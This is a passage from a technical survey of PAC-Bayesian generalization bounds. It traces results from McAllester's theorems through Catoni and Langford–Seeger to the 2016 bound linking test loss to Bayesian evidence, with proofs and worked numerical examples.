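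A prior can divide up these chances. If the learner accepts a total failure probability of δ, rule θ gets the share δ·π(θ), and the shares sum to δ. Setting exp(−2ns²) equal to the share gives, for all rules at once,

L(θ) ≤ L_n(θ) + √( [ln(1/π(θ)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1998) noted this inequality as the simplest example of a PAC-Bayesian theorem. A rule with a high prior probability gets a tighter bound, and the inequality holds even if the prior doesn't describe the world correctly. But it is useless for continuous parameters, because each setting has prior probability zero, which makes ln(1/π(θ)) infinite.

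### The mass of the surviving rules

One can avoid this problem by measuring a whole region of parameter space. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, assumed that some rule in the class labels every example correctly. The parameter settings that make no training errors then form a region, and the guarantee improves with its volume. They measured this volume by a ball that fits inside the region. Guedj (2019) traces McAllester's theorems to remarks in their paper.

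McAllester's 1998 theorem for learners that fit the data perfectly replaces the geometric volume with prior mass. A bound of this type takes only a few lines to prove. Let V be the set of rules with no training errors, and let ρ be the prior restricted to V and rescaled to sum to one. A rule with test error L(θ) survives n independent examples with probability (1−L(θ))ⁿ. Now give each survivor the score (1−L(θ))⁻ⁿ and each eliminated rule the score 0. Every rule then has an expected score of at most 1, and so does the prior-weighted average of the scores. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity whose mean is at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, therefore, the average score is at most 1/δ. Dividing by π(V) turns this into an average over the survivors alone:

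E_ρ (1−L)⁻ⁿ ≤ 1/(δ·π(V)).

The function (1−x)⁻ⁿ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

E_ρ L ≤ 1 − (δ·π(V))^(1/n) ≤ [ −ln π(V) + ln(1/δ) ] / n.

Suppose there are 2²⁰ rules, about a million, all equally likely under the prior, and 2¹⁰ of them survive 100 examples. The survivors have prior mass 2⁻¹⁰, so −ln π(V) is 6.93 nats. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) adds 3.00 nats. The average test error of the survivors is then at most 9.5%, or 9.9% by the simpler formula on the right. If the learner picks one particular survivor, the bound uses that rule's prior mass, 2⁻²⁰, and rises to 15.5%. Naming one of the 2²⁰ rules takes 20 bits, but a learner who draws a survivor at random gets ten of those bits back, as in Hinton and van Camp's coding scheme.

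The prior mass of the survivors is an evidence if each rule is treated as a probabilistic model that gives probability 1 to the label it predicts and 0 to any other. The likelihood of the training labels is then 1 for a survivor and 0 for every other rule, so averaging it over the prior gives Z_n = π(V). The rescaled prior ρ is the Bayesian posterior, and the free energy is −ln π(V), which is exactly ten bits in the example. The bound on the right is therefore F_n/n + ln(1/δ)/n. In this special case, the free energy per sample limited the error of a Bayesian posterior eighteen years before Germain and colleagues bounded the test loss by the evidence for probabilistic models in general.

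In the 1999 journal version of the paper, McAllester presented the theorems as an alternative to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of how rich a class of rules is. Unlike that dimension, which depends only on the class, the mass π(V) depends on the sample, so the same learner gets a tighter bound on data that many of its rules can fit.

### Learners that make mistakes

Few learners fit their data perfectly, and a rule that gives probability 0 to every label but its own has infinite log loss after a single mistake. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, therefore allowed training errors and also let the learner choose any distribution ρ, not only a restriction of the prior. In the form he published in 2003, the theorem covers every loss between 0 and 1:

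E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L_n + √( [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2] / (2n−1) ).

The KL divergence plays the role of the prior mass. If ρ is the prior restricted to a set U, the divergence is exactly −ln π(U), and if ρ puts all its mass on one rule θ, it is ln(1/π(θ)), so the theorem nearly reproduces the simple budget argument. McAllester thought the theorem improved on that argument for posteriors spread over exponentially many rules with similar training errors, such as mixtures of decision trees. The guarantee applies to a learner who draws one rule at random from ρ. He expected an average over all the rules to predict better, but left open whether one could prove a better guarantee for the average.

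The square root is expensive when there are few training errors. For the 2¹⁰ survivors, this formula gives a limit of 28.8%, three times the 9.5% above. In the early 2000s, John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the difference between the two losses with a divergence that suits error rates better:

kl(E_ρ L_n ‖ E_ρ L) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n,

where kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) is the KL divergence between two coins with biases q and p. The learner knows the training loss q and solves numerically for the largest test loss p that satisfies the inequality. The term ln(2√n) comes from Andreas Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which also shows that removing the √n, if it is possible at all, would take a completely different proof.

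Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p−q)², the Langford–Seeger bound implies a square-root bound much like McAllester's. At zero training error, however, kl(0‖p) = −ln(1−p), so the limit shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, apart from logarithms. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) derives a formula that covers the cases in between, for losses averaged over data sets. The same algebra works here. Writing K for the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger bound,

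E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L_n + K + √(2K·E_ρ L_n).

The square root is multiplied by the training loss, so it matters less the better the learner fits the data.

Olivier Catoni's bound of 2007, as Germain and colleagues state it, has an inverse temperature β that the learner fixes in advance:

E_ρ L ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β·E_ρ L_n − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−β)).

The table shows the limits on the average test error for the 2¹⁰ survivors and for a second learner with more data but some training errors, all with δ = 0.05.

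| Bound | 100 examples, no training errors, KL = 6.93 | 1,000 examples, 10% training errors, KL = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| Langford–Seeger | 12.1% | 18.4% |
| Catoni, β = 0.7 | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Catoni, β = 5 | 9.5% | 41.0% |

Catoni's bound gives the lowest limit in both columns, but with a different β in each. If the learner could pick the best β without loosening the bound, Catoni's bound would equal the Langford–Seeger bound without the ln(2√n). *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* proves this equivalence for averages over data sets. In effect, the Langford–Seeger bound includes that logarithm because it doesn't require the learner to choose β beforehand.

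### The proof

These bounds share a three-step proof, which Alquier gives for losses in a fixed range and Germain and colleagues state for general losses. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a prior π and an inverse temperature β > 0. For each θ, the training loss L_n(θ) understates the test loss L(θ) by the gap L(θ) − L_n(θ).

The proof starts from the variational identity. The calculation that proved it for the training loss works for any function h of the parameters, and gives, for every distribution ρ,

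E_ρ h ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π e^h.

This step is a change of measure: it replaces an average over ρ, which the learner chose with the data in hand, by an average over π, which does not depend on them. Take h to be βn times the gap:

βn·(E_ρ L − E_ρ L_n) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln X, where X = E_π exp( βn·(L − L_n) ).

Nobody can compute X, because it contains the unknown test losses. But X is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds its own mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, therefore, ln X is at most Ψ + ln(1/δ), where

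Ψ = ln E_data X = ln E_π E_data exp( βn·(L − L_n) ).

Dividing by βn gives the general theorem:

E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L_n + [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ ] / (βn).

It remains to bound Ψ. For a fixed θ, the inner average is a moment generating function, the mean of an exponential of a random quantity. The observations are independent, so it splits into n equal factors, one per observation. If the loss always lies in an interval of length C, Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(β²C²/8). So Ψ is at most nβ²C²/8, and

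E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L_n + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(βn) + βC²/8.

Lowering β increases the middle term and decreases the last one. For the learner with 1,000 examples, the best β is about 0.43, which gives a limit of 20.7%, while β = 1 gives 24.8%. If β stays fixed as the data accumulate, the last term does not shrink to zero. The learner can make both terms shrink by lowering β in proportion to 1/√n.

The best β depends on KL(ρ‖π), which is known only after training, but the theorem doesn't allow β to depend on the data. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem to several values of β and divide the failure probability among them. Ten values add ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the numerator, which raises the bound only slightly when n is large. Alquier credits Langford and Rich Caruana (2002) with spacing the values geometrically, so that their number grows only like ln n and the added term like ln ln n.

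Catoni's bound follows from a different choice of h. For a loss between 0 and 1, the curve e^(−βℓ) lies on or below the straight line 1 − (1−e^(−β))ℓ. The mean of e^(−βℓ) over one observation is therefore at most 1 − (1−e^(−β))L. Now take

h = −n·ln( 1 − (1−e^(−β))·L ) − βn·L_n.

With this h, the mean of e^h is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero and can be dropped from the bound. The change of measure and Markov's inequality apply as before, and Jensen's inequality then lets us solve for E_ρ L. When the training loss is zero, taking β to infinity recovers the bound for the surviving rules.

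For the Langford–Seeger bound, h is n·kl(L_n‖L), and the mean of e^h is at most 2√n. In *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, Laviolette derives this bound and McAllester's from one theorem, in which one can choose how to measure the distance between training and test loss.

### What the assumptions do

The exponential splits into n factors because the examples are independent. Suppose all 2²⁰ rules label at random, with a test error of 50%, and the sample consists of ten different examples, each copied ten times. About 2¹⁰ rules will fit the whole sample, because each has a one in 2¹⁰ chance of labelling the ten examples correctly. Counting the copies as 100 independent examples gives a limit of 9.5% on the test error of these rules, which is false. With n = 10 the limit is 63%, which is true but not very useful. Laviolette points out that the proof of the Langford–Seeger bound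 uses independence when it takes the number of training errors to follow a binomial distribution.

The prior must be fixed in advance because Ψ averages over the data separately for each θ, with π held constant. If a learner saw which rules survived and then chose a uniform prior over them, π(V) would be 1 and the limit would be 3%, but no theorem supports that figure. The learner can still use any knowledge from outside the sample, including other data. McAllester recommends giving high prior probability to rules that seem likely to fit well, because the limit is good only if some of those rules do.

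Controlling the tails of the loss keeps Ψ finite. Otherwise, a rule may occasionally have an enormous loss that the sample misses, so its training loss can look low. A bounded loss rules this out, but log loss is unbounded. For a fair coin, with log loss, β = 1 and a uniform prior on the bias, Ψ is infinite from the second toss on, because biases close to 0 or 1 have huge test losses. The 2016 bounds therefore need an extra condition.

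The confidence level matters much less. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 3.9 nats to the numerator, or 0.004 nats per example when n is 1,000. The probability 1−δ is taken over repeated draws of the sample, and is not a posterior probability that the bound holds for the observed data.

### Every posterior at once

With a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner can train on all the data and compute the limit from the same data, because X does not contain ρ. The change of measure holds algebraically for every ρ on any data set, so chance enters only through X. When X is below its threshold, the limits for all posteriors hold simultaneously. The learner can therefore try thousands of posteriors and keep the one with the lowest limit. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) makes the same point about a posterior chosen by minimising the bound itself.

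The learner may choose ρ after seeing the data, but the KL term loosens the bound as ρ diverges from π. If the learner ignores the data and keeps ρ = π, the term is zero and the bound reduces to an ordinary one for a single predictor fixed in advance. The more the data influence the choice, the further ρ usually moves from π. The posterior ρ need not come from Bayes' theorem. It can be a Gaussian centred on the result of an optimisation procedure, for example, provided the learner can compute its training loss and its divergence from the prior.

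Once Ψ is bounded, the right-hand side of these bounds contains only known quantities, whereas Kakade and Ng's guarantee compares the learner with an unobservable test loss. The bounds therefore give a certificate such as "at most 12% errors, with 99% confidence". Alquier notes that the learner can't tell from such a certificate whether another method, or more data, would have done better.

For a fixed β, the terms ln(1/δ) and Ψ are the same for every posterior, so minimising the general bound means minimising

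E_ρ L_n + KL(ρ‖π)/(βn).

For a fixed β, the variational identity shows that the Gibbs posterior minimises β·E_ρ L_n + KL(ρ‖π)/n. Catoni's bound increases with this quantity, so the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound too. McAllester proved that a Gibbs posterior also minimises his square-root bound when the number of rules is finite. For that bound, the best β depends on the resulting posterior's KL divergence from the prior, and the bound can have several local minima as β varies.

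He also showed that a cruder posterior does almost as well. Under mild conditions on a continuous loss and prior, the learner can use the prior restricted to the parameter settings whose training loss falls in a certain band of width 1/n. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the band's prior mass, so a slightly higher training loss can be worth accepting if many more settings achieve it. Alquier makes a similar observation about Gibbs posteriors on a finite set of rules. With a uniform prior and a suitable β, their guarantee is never worse than the standard one for the single best-fitting rule, and is better when many rules fit almost equally well.

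These results concern the average loss over draws from the posterior, so an individual draw could be worse. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) gives a high-probability bound on the gap between training and test error for a single draw from the Gibbs posterior. The bound is smaller when the prior puts more total mass on rules with similar or lower training error.

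Putting the Gibbs posterior into the general theorem turns the training loss and the divergence into a single logarithm:

E_ρ L ≤ −(1/(βn))·ln E_π exp(−βn·L_n) + [ln(1/δ) + Ψ]/(βn).

The average inside the logarithm has the same form as the evidence, with β scaling the training loss. With log loss and β = 1, this average is the evidence, and the first term is the free energy per sample.

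## 2016: test loss bounded by evidence per sample

The last formula contains the free energy per sample, but it gives a usable bound on the test loss only if we can bound Ψ, the term for how far training losses can fall below test losses. Before 2016, PAC-Bayes theorems covered bounded losses or rather special settings, and log loss is unbounded. Still, several people had noticed how much the evidence resembles a PAC-Bayes bound.

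### Near misses

Matthias Seeger applied PAC-Bayes bounds to Gaussian process classifiers in the early 2000s, and remarked in a 2003 doctoral thesis that the log marginal likelihood involves a similar trade-off. But Seeger's bounds were on error rates, so their training loss counts mistakes, and adding a KL divergence to that count doesn't give the free energy of the probabilistic model.

Banerjee's *On Bayesian Bounds* (2006) showed that PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian log-loss bounds like Kakade and Ng's both follow from the change of measure in the previous section, with different choices of the function h. One choice gives the Langford–Seeger bound on the test loss. Another, h = −n·L_n, gives a bound on the free energy, F_n ≤ n·E_ρ L_n + KL(ρ‖π). The paper had no inequality that contained both the test loss and the free energy.

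Tong Zhang, also in 2006, proved bounds that the Gibbs posterior minimises and noted that with log loss this is the Bayesian posterior. But the quantity that Zhang bounded was not directly the test loss. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let

M(θ) = −ln E exp(−ℓ(θ, x)),

where the expectation is over a new observation x, and take h = n·(M − L_n). For each θ, the mean of e^h over data sets is exactly 1, so the proof in the previous section gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

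E_{ρ_n} M ≤ F_n/n + ln(1/δ)/n.

This result needs no assumption about the tails of the loss, but M can be far below the test loss. With log loss, M(θ) is minus the logarithm of the average probability that θ gives to a new observation, while the test loss L(θ) is the average of minus the logarithm of each probability. For a fair coin, every bias θ gives an average probability of 1/2. M is therefore 0.693 for every θ, so a bound on M can't be used to distinguish a bias of 0.5 from a bias of 0.99.

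Peter Grünwald wrote out the identity between the evidence and the PAC-Bayes trade-off in *The Safe Bayesian* (2012), which is about choosing β when the model is wrong. The paper gives no explicit bound on the test loss, because that would require dealing with Ψ.

### The bound

Germain and colleagues started from the general theorem of the previous section, in the form that Alquier, James Ridgway and Nicolas Chopin had given it shortly before. They set β = 1, used log loss, and put in the Bayesian posterior. The training loss and the KL term then add up to the free energy per sample:

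E_{ρ_n} L ≤ F_n/n + ln(1/δ)/n + Ψ/n.

For a single parameter setting, let

ψ_θ = ln E exp( L(θ) − ℓ(θ, x) ).

ψ_θ is the test loss L(θ) minus M(θ), which is never negative by Jensen's inequality. Since the observations are independent, Ψ = ln E_π exp(n·ψ_θ). If ψ_θ is below some number for every θ that the prior allows, then so is Ψ/n.

The size of ψ_θ depends on the tails of the loss, and is large when rare, enormous losses make up much of the average. Germain and colleagues describe the tails with two numbers, a variance factor s² and a scale c. A loss is sub-gamma with these parameters if

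ln E exp( t·(L − ℓ) ) ≤ t²s² / (2(1−ct)) for all t between 0 and 1/c.

If L − ℓ is Gaussian, this holds with s² equal to its variance and c = 0. A positive c allows heavier tails. At β = 1 only t = 1 matters, so c has to be less than 1, and the result is

E_{ρ_n} L ≤ F_n/n + ln(1/δ)/n + s²/(2(1−c)).

With δ = 0.05 and a thousand observations, the middle term is 0.003 nats. A reviewer of Germain and colleagues' paper wrote that people had long conjectured links between PAC-Bayes theory and Bayesian inference, and that the paper was, to the reviewer's knowledge, the first theoretically complete demonstration of them.

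### When the loss is bounded

One can avoid assumptions about tails by excluding parameter settings whose log loss could leave some interval from a to b. Catoni's bound, rescaled to this interval, then gives

E_{ρ_n} L ≤ a + (b−a)/(1−e^(a−b)) · [ 1 − exp( a − F_n/n − ln(1/δ)/n ) ].

The right-hand side still increases with the free energy, so for the same a and b, a model with higher evidence gets a smaller bound. A reviewer asked whether a prior with this restriction depends on the data, which would invalidate the theorem. The prior doesn't have to depend on the data, as long as the losses stay in the interval for every possible observation, not just the observed ones.

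For the coin, we can decide before the first toss to allow only biases between 0.1 and 0.9, with a uniform prior over that range. Log loss then lies between 0.105 and 2.303 nats. Seven heads in ten tosses give a free energy of 6.98 nats, and with δ = 0.05 the upper bound on the posterior's test loss is 1.56 nats per toss. This bound is weak, since always predicting heads with probability 1/2 gives a loss of only 0.693 nats per toss.

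More data does not close the gap between the bound and the test loss. If the coin is fair, the free energy per toss and the posterior's test loss both approach 0.693 as the tosses accumulate, but the bound approaches 1.204. This equals the test loss of a bias of 0.1, the worst that the prior allows. If the prior allowed only biases between 0.3 and 0.7, the bound would approach 0.780. The worst predictors in the prior therefore still determine how tight the bound can become, even after the posterior gives almost no weight to them.

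The general theorem has the same problem. When n is large, the average of exp(n·ψ_θ) over the prior depends almost entirely on the settings with the largest ψ_θ, so Ψ/n approaches that largest value instead of zero.

### The term that does not shrink

In linear regression one can work out s² and c. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance σ_x² in each of d directions, and the outcome is w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_ε². The prior over weights is N(0, σ_π²I), and the model assumes a noise variance of σ². For log loss, Germain and colleagues obtain

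s² = (1/σ²)·[ σ_x²·(σ_π²·d + ‖w*‖²) + σ_ε²·(1−c) ], c = σ_x²σ_π²/σ².

Their numerical example has 20 weights, ‖w*‖² = 1/4, σ_x² = 1, σ_π² = 1/100, σ_ε² = 1/9 and σ² = 2. This gives c = 0.005 and

s² = ½·(0.20 + 0.25 + 0.11) = 0.280,

so the last term of the bound is 0.280/1.99, or 0.141 nats. Of this, 0.050 nats come from the spread of the prior over the 20 weights, 0.063 from the distance between the prior's centre and the true weights, and 0.028 from the noise. The best possible test loss in this example is 1.293 nats, and however much data arrive, the limit never falls below about 1.434.

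The distance from the prior to the true weights therefore enters the bound in two places. It raises the free energy by about ‖w*‖²/(2σ_π²), or 12.5 nats in total, as in Kakade and Ng's theorem, and this contribution shrinks as 1/n when divided by the sample size. The distance also contributes to s², and that contribution does not shrink as n grows.

The bound also makes a wide prior much less attractive. Under Kakade and Ng's theorem, raising the prior variance guarded against distant parameters and added little to the bound. Here, raising σ_π² from 0.01 to 1 increases the free energy by only about 34 nats when n is large, which is negligible per observation. But the term s²/(2(1−c)) rises from 0.14 to 10.2 nats per observation, because a wide prior includes many weight vectors that predict terribly. Once σ_π² reaches 2, c reaches 1 and the formula no longer applies. A Bayesian who chose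 a vague prior to be safe would get no useful guarantee from the bound.

This bound is also difficult to use in practice because it contains ‖w*‖² and the noise variance, which the learner does not know, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds for error rates contain only known quantities. The learner has to assume upper limits for both, and the quality of the certificate depends on those assumptions. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) relaxes the requirement somewhat with a bound for sub-gamma losses that does not require the learner to know both parameters of the bounding distribution. This newer bound measures the gap between training and test loss with a KL divergence between gamma distributions instead of a simple difference.

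### Tails for every parameter setting

The 2016 paper's definition of a sub-gamma loss needs a correction. Germain and colleagues state the condition for an average over both the observations and θ drawn from the prior. Their proof then multiplies n of these averages, as if each observation had its own draw of θ, but in Ψ all n observations share the same θ. The proof therefore uses the n-th power of an average where it needs the average of an n-th power, which is at least as large.

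The bound above is correct if we require the condition for each θ separately, as Alquier does in the corresponding theorem for losses with Gaussian-like tails. But linear regression with a Gaussian prior then no longer satisfies the condition, because no single s² works for weight vectors of every length.

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, with Germain among the authors, restate the 2016 regression result only for βn below 1/c. With c = 0.005 this means that at β = 1 it covers samples of fewer than 200 observations. They also evaluate Ψ for Gaussian inputs without the loose step in the earlier derivation. The same calculation for log loss gives

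ψ_w = v/(2σ²) − ½·ln(1 + v/σ²), where v = σ_x²·‖w−w*‖² + σ_ε².

In the example, Ψ/n is about 0.017 nats for ten observations and 0.020 for a hundred, far less than 0.141, but it is infinite from 200 observations on. For long weight vectors, the exponent n·ψ_w grows roughly like n‖w‖²/4, while the logarithm of the prior density falls like 50‖w‖². At n = 200, the growth is large enough to cancel the fall, and these vectors make the average infinite even though they are too improbable to ever be drawn in practice.

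Restricting the same Gaussian prior to weight vectors of length at most 0.75 solves the problem. The restriction discards fewer than one in 10,000 draws from the original prior and leaves the free energy practically unchanged, since the true weights have length 0.5. The largest ψ_w is now 0.114 nats, at the weight vector of length 0.75 that points away from w*. The evidence bound then holds at every sample size with 0.114 as its last term, slightly lower than the 0.141 from the paper's formula.

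*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) builds on the same general theorem. It also puts the condition on individual predictors, controlling Ψ by assuming a bound on the loss that can differ between hypotheses.

### β = 1 or β = 1/√n

The permanent gap comes from setting β = 1. For general β, the sub-gamma condition makes the last term of the bound βs²/(2(1−βc)), which shrinks roughly in proportion to β. With β = 1/√n, this term goes to zero as n grows. For a loss between a and b, the last term is β(b−a)²/8, which also goes to zero with this choice of β.

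Germain and colleagues have 1/2 instead of this 1/8 because they let L − ℓ range from −(b−a) to b−a, an interval of length 2(b−a). For a fixed θ, however, L(θ) is a constant, so the interval has length b−a and Hoeffding's lemma gives 1/8, the constant Shalaeva and colleagues use. At β = 1, with a loss between 1 and 4, the term is 4.5 nats with 1/2 and 1.125 nats with 1/8.

Lowering β to 1/√n removes the gap but divides the KL divergence by √n instead of n, so after 10,000 observations each nat of divergence adds 0.01 nats to the bound instead of 0.0001. The bound is then minimized by the Gibbs posterior proportional to π·exp(−√n·L_n) rather than the ordinary posterior. This Gibbs posterior treats 10,000 observations as if there were only 100. The bound's minimum value also differs from the free energy per sample, because the exact link with the evidence exists only at β = 1.

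The table shows this calculation for the regression example with 10,000 observations, the restricted prior and δ = 0.05. The values are typical, in nats, and each is rounded separately. The best possible test loss is 1.293.

| β in the bound | Posterior | Training loss | [KL + ln(1/δ)]/(βn) | Tail term | Limit on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 1.294 | 0.004 | 0.114 | 1.413 |
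| 0.2 | Gibbs, β = 0.2 | 1.298 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 1.344 |
| 0.01 | Gibbs, β = 0.01 | 1.354 | 0.051 | 0.002 | 1.407 |
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 1.294 | 0.445 | 0.002 | 1.741 |

Lowering β while keeping the ordinary posterior makes the bound much worse. Switching to the matching Gibbs posterior brings the bound back down to 1.407, slightly below its value for β = 1. But this posterior's actual test loss is about 1.354, compared with about 1.294 for the ordinary posterior, and that increase is ten times as large as the improvement in the bound. In this example, an intermediate β does better than either standard choice. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) describes having to choose such a parameter before seeing the data as a standing issue in the field.

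With more data, β = 1/√n gives the tighter bound. After a million observations, the bound with this β and its own Gibbs posterior is within about 0.03 nats of the best possible test loss, while the gap at β = 1 is still 0.114 nats. But *Learning the learning rate*, an abstract on adapting β when the model is wrong, calls 1/√n too low for data not chosen by an adversary.

With the unrestricted Gaussian prior, β = 1/√n eventually makes Ψ infinite, because βn equals √n, which passes 1/c = 200 at 40,000 observations. Holding βn fixed below 200 keeps Ψ finite, and Shalaeva and colleagues show that Ψ then goes to zero as n grows. However, the KL divergence is still divided by the fixed βn, so that part of the bound does not go to zero.

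Models that fit the training data exactly are an exception to much of this. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* applies the result with the divisor √n, which gives

E_ρ L ≤ [F_n + ln(1/δ) + s²/2]/√n.

It cites the 2016 paper for this, although the corollary it cites divides by n and has a constant s²/2. When every parameter setting in the posterior has zero training loss, only the KL divergence is left to minimise, so the best of these posteriors is the same for every β and the free energy remains in the formula. The bound then goes to zero if the free energy grows more slowly than √n.

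### The bounds on simulated data

Germain and colleagues computed their bounds for the regression example on simulated samples of 10 to a million observations, always with the ordinary posterior and δ = 0.05. Some of these bounds apply only to bounded losses, so for those they clipped the log loss to between 1 and 4.

They report that the sub-gamma bound was tighter than the other two for samples up to a million. Its distance from the true test loss settled at the 0.14 nats that the formula predicts. The version of Catoni's bound above also kept a permanent gap, which was larger. With a = 1 and b = 4, that bound levels off at about 1.80 nats. The bound with β = 1/√n converges to the test loss, but gave good guarantees only from roughly 100,000 observations. The simple bound with β = 1 and the term (b−a)²/2 was so high, between 5.8 and 6.4, that they left it off the plot. With Hoeffding's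 constant, it would have been between about 2.4 and 3.0.

The comparison favours the sub-gamma bound in two ways. The bound is computed from the true ‖w*‖² and noise variance, which a learner would not have. Its proof also doesn't cover the Gaussian prior when there are more than 199 observations, though the calculation with the restricted prior suggests that the curve is still about right. The paper warns that other settings can change the result, since a large s makes the sub-gamma bound worse, just as a wide interval does for the others.

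### Choosing between models and averaging them

So far the bound concerns one model. Suppose a statistician has m models, each with its own prior, and wants to pick one after seeing the data. Dividing the failure probability equally, as one can among rules or values of β, gives each model δ/m. With probability at least 1−δ, for all models i at once,

E L ≤ F_{n,i}/n + ln(1/δ)/n + ln(m)/n + s²/(2(1−c)),

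where F_{n,i} is the free energy of model i and the average on the left is over that model's posterior. Selecting among m models adds ln m to the numerator, whatever their size. With 1,000 observations, choosing among a hundred models adds 0.005 nats. The model with the highest evidence has the lowest limit, so a Bayesian who compares models by their evidence and a learning theorist who compares them by this bound choose the same one.

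This agreement depends on using the same s² and c for all models, as the corollary does, with values that cover every model in the comparison. In the regression formula, s² grows with the number of weights. If it were recomputed for each model, every additional weight would raise the bound by 0.0025 nats per observation. That is 25 nats of free energy after 10,000 observations, whereas a useless weight lowers the evidence by only about 2 nats. The bound and the evidence could then disagree strongly about larger models.

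The statistician may also decline to choose and average over the models. Give each model a prior probability of 1/m and treat the label of the model as one more parameter. The evidence of the combined model is the average of the individual evidences, so its free energy is

F_n = −ln( (Z_1 + … + Z_m)/m ).

If one picks the best model, the corresponding quantity is −ln(max Z_i/m). This is larger than the quantity for the Bayesian average, because a sum of positive numbers exceeds its largest member, so the bound for the average is always tighter. Picking one model puts all the probability on that model, which gives a KL divergence from the uniform distribution of exactly ln m. The Bayesian average keeps some probability on the other models, so its divergence is smaller.

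For the ten tosses with seven heads, choosing the fair-coin model over the uniform-prior model gives 6.93 + 0.69 = 7.62 nats. Averaging the two gives 7.05 nats, a reduction of 0.057 nats per toss. The total reduction is at most ln m for m models, and it approaches zero when one model has nearly all the evidence. So for large samples and a handful of models, the bound gives little reason to prefer averaging. Germain and colleagues suggest computing both values to see how much selection adds in a given case.

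### Fifteen points from a sine curve

To illustrate the trade-off, Germain and colleagues repeated an experiment from Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. They drew 15 values of x uniformly between 0 and 2π and set y equal to sin x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/4. Then they fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 7, with a prior variance of 200 on every coefficient and an assumed noise variance of 1/2.

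The free energy was lowest for degree 3, in agreement with Bishop's finding. Its two parts are the training loss and the KL divergence. The training loss dropped sharply between degree 2 and degree 3, since a cubic can follow one period of a sine wave and a parabola can't. The KL divergence rose with every degree, and beyond degree 3 this rise outweighed the small gains in fit. On 1,000 new test points, the more complex polynomials also tended to have a higher loss.

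None of the seven models was correct, because the true function was a sine, not a polynomial, and the assumed noise variance was twice the real one. The bound does not require a correct model. This example uses one small textbook data set, so it shows how the trade-off works but not how reliably the trade-off finds the best model.

### What the bound penalises

People often summarise results like these by saying that the PAC-Bayes bound penalises complexity. For a given model and data set, F_n is a fixed number, so minimising the bound can only mean choosing ρ or choosing between models. In both cases the penalty is the KL divergence. For Bayesian linear regression it has an explicit form:

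KL(ρ_n‖π) = ‖ŵ‖²/(2σ_π²) + ½·Σ ( ln r_j − 1 + 1/r_j ).

Here ŵ is the posterior mean, and r_j is the ratio of the posterior's precision (one over the variance) to the prior's in direction j. The first term is a distance term like Kakade and Ng's, and the sum grows as the posterior narrows.

The number of parameters doesn't appear on its own. If the data carry no information about some direction, r_j is 1 and ŵ has no component along it, so that direction adds nothing. Adding a thousand such parameters wouldn't change the free energy, but a single parameter whose posterior mean is ten prior standard deviations from zero adds 50 nats. In the example with 20 weights and 10,000 observations, the KL divergence is about 41.5 nats, with 12.0 from the distance and 29.5 from the narrowing (about 1.5 per weight).

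The penalty on high-degree polynomials in Bishop's experiment also depends on the prior. Since x goes up to 6.28, x⁷ can reach almost 400,000, so the coefficient of x⁷ has to be tiny and the data determine it very precisely. The prior had a standard deviation of 14 for every coefficient. If the data determine a coefficient to within 0.001, the narrowing from prior to posterior alone adds about 9 nats to the free energy. A prior concentrated on small coefficients for high powers would have made the penalty on the same polynomials much smaller, and a prior centred on a good polynomial of degree 7 could have given that model the lowest free energy.

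## 2012–2020: wrong models and tempered posteriors

The 2016 evidence bound holds even when the model is wrong, but it applies to the Gibbs loss, which is the average loss of single parameter settings drawn from the posterior. Bayesians usually average the predictions instead, and when the model is wrong, that average can behave differently from any single parameter setting. Researchers responded by changing the posterior in two ways. Some lowered β to weaken the influence of the data, and others rewarded posteriors whose parameter settings make different predictions.

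### What averaging adds

Write p_ρ(x) for the averaged prediction, E_ρ p(x | θ), so that the predictive loss on a new observation x is −ln p_ρ(x). By Jensen's inequality, the Gibbs loss is never smaller. To find the size of the gap, update ρ on x by Bayes' theorem, which gives ρ_x = ρ·p(x | θ)/p_ρ(x). Then

KL(ρ‖ρ_x) = E_ρ[ −ln p(x | θ) ] − [ −ln p_ρ(x) ].

The right-hand side is the Gibbs loss minus the predictive loss, so the gap between these losses is the KL divergence of the current posterior from the posterior after also observing x. The gap is small if all likely settings give x about the same probability, and large if x would rule out many of them.

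Suppose half the data come from a normal distribution N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), but the model is a single normal distribution N(θ, 1). The test loss of θ is

L(θ) = ½ ln 2π + ½·E(x−θ)² = 0.919 + (5 + θ²)/2,

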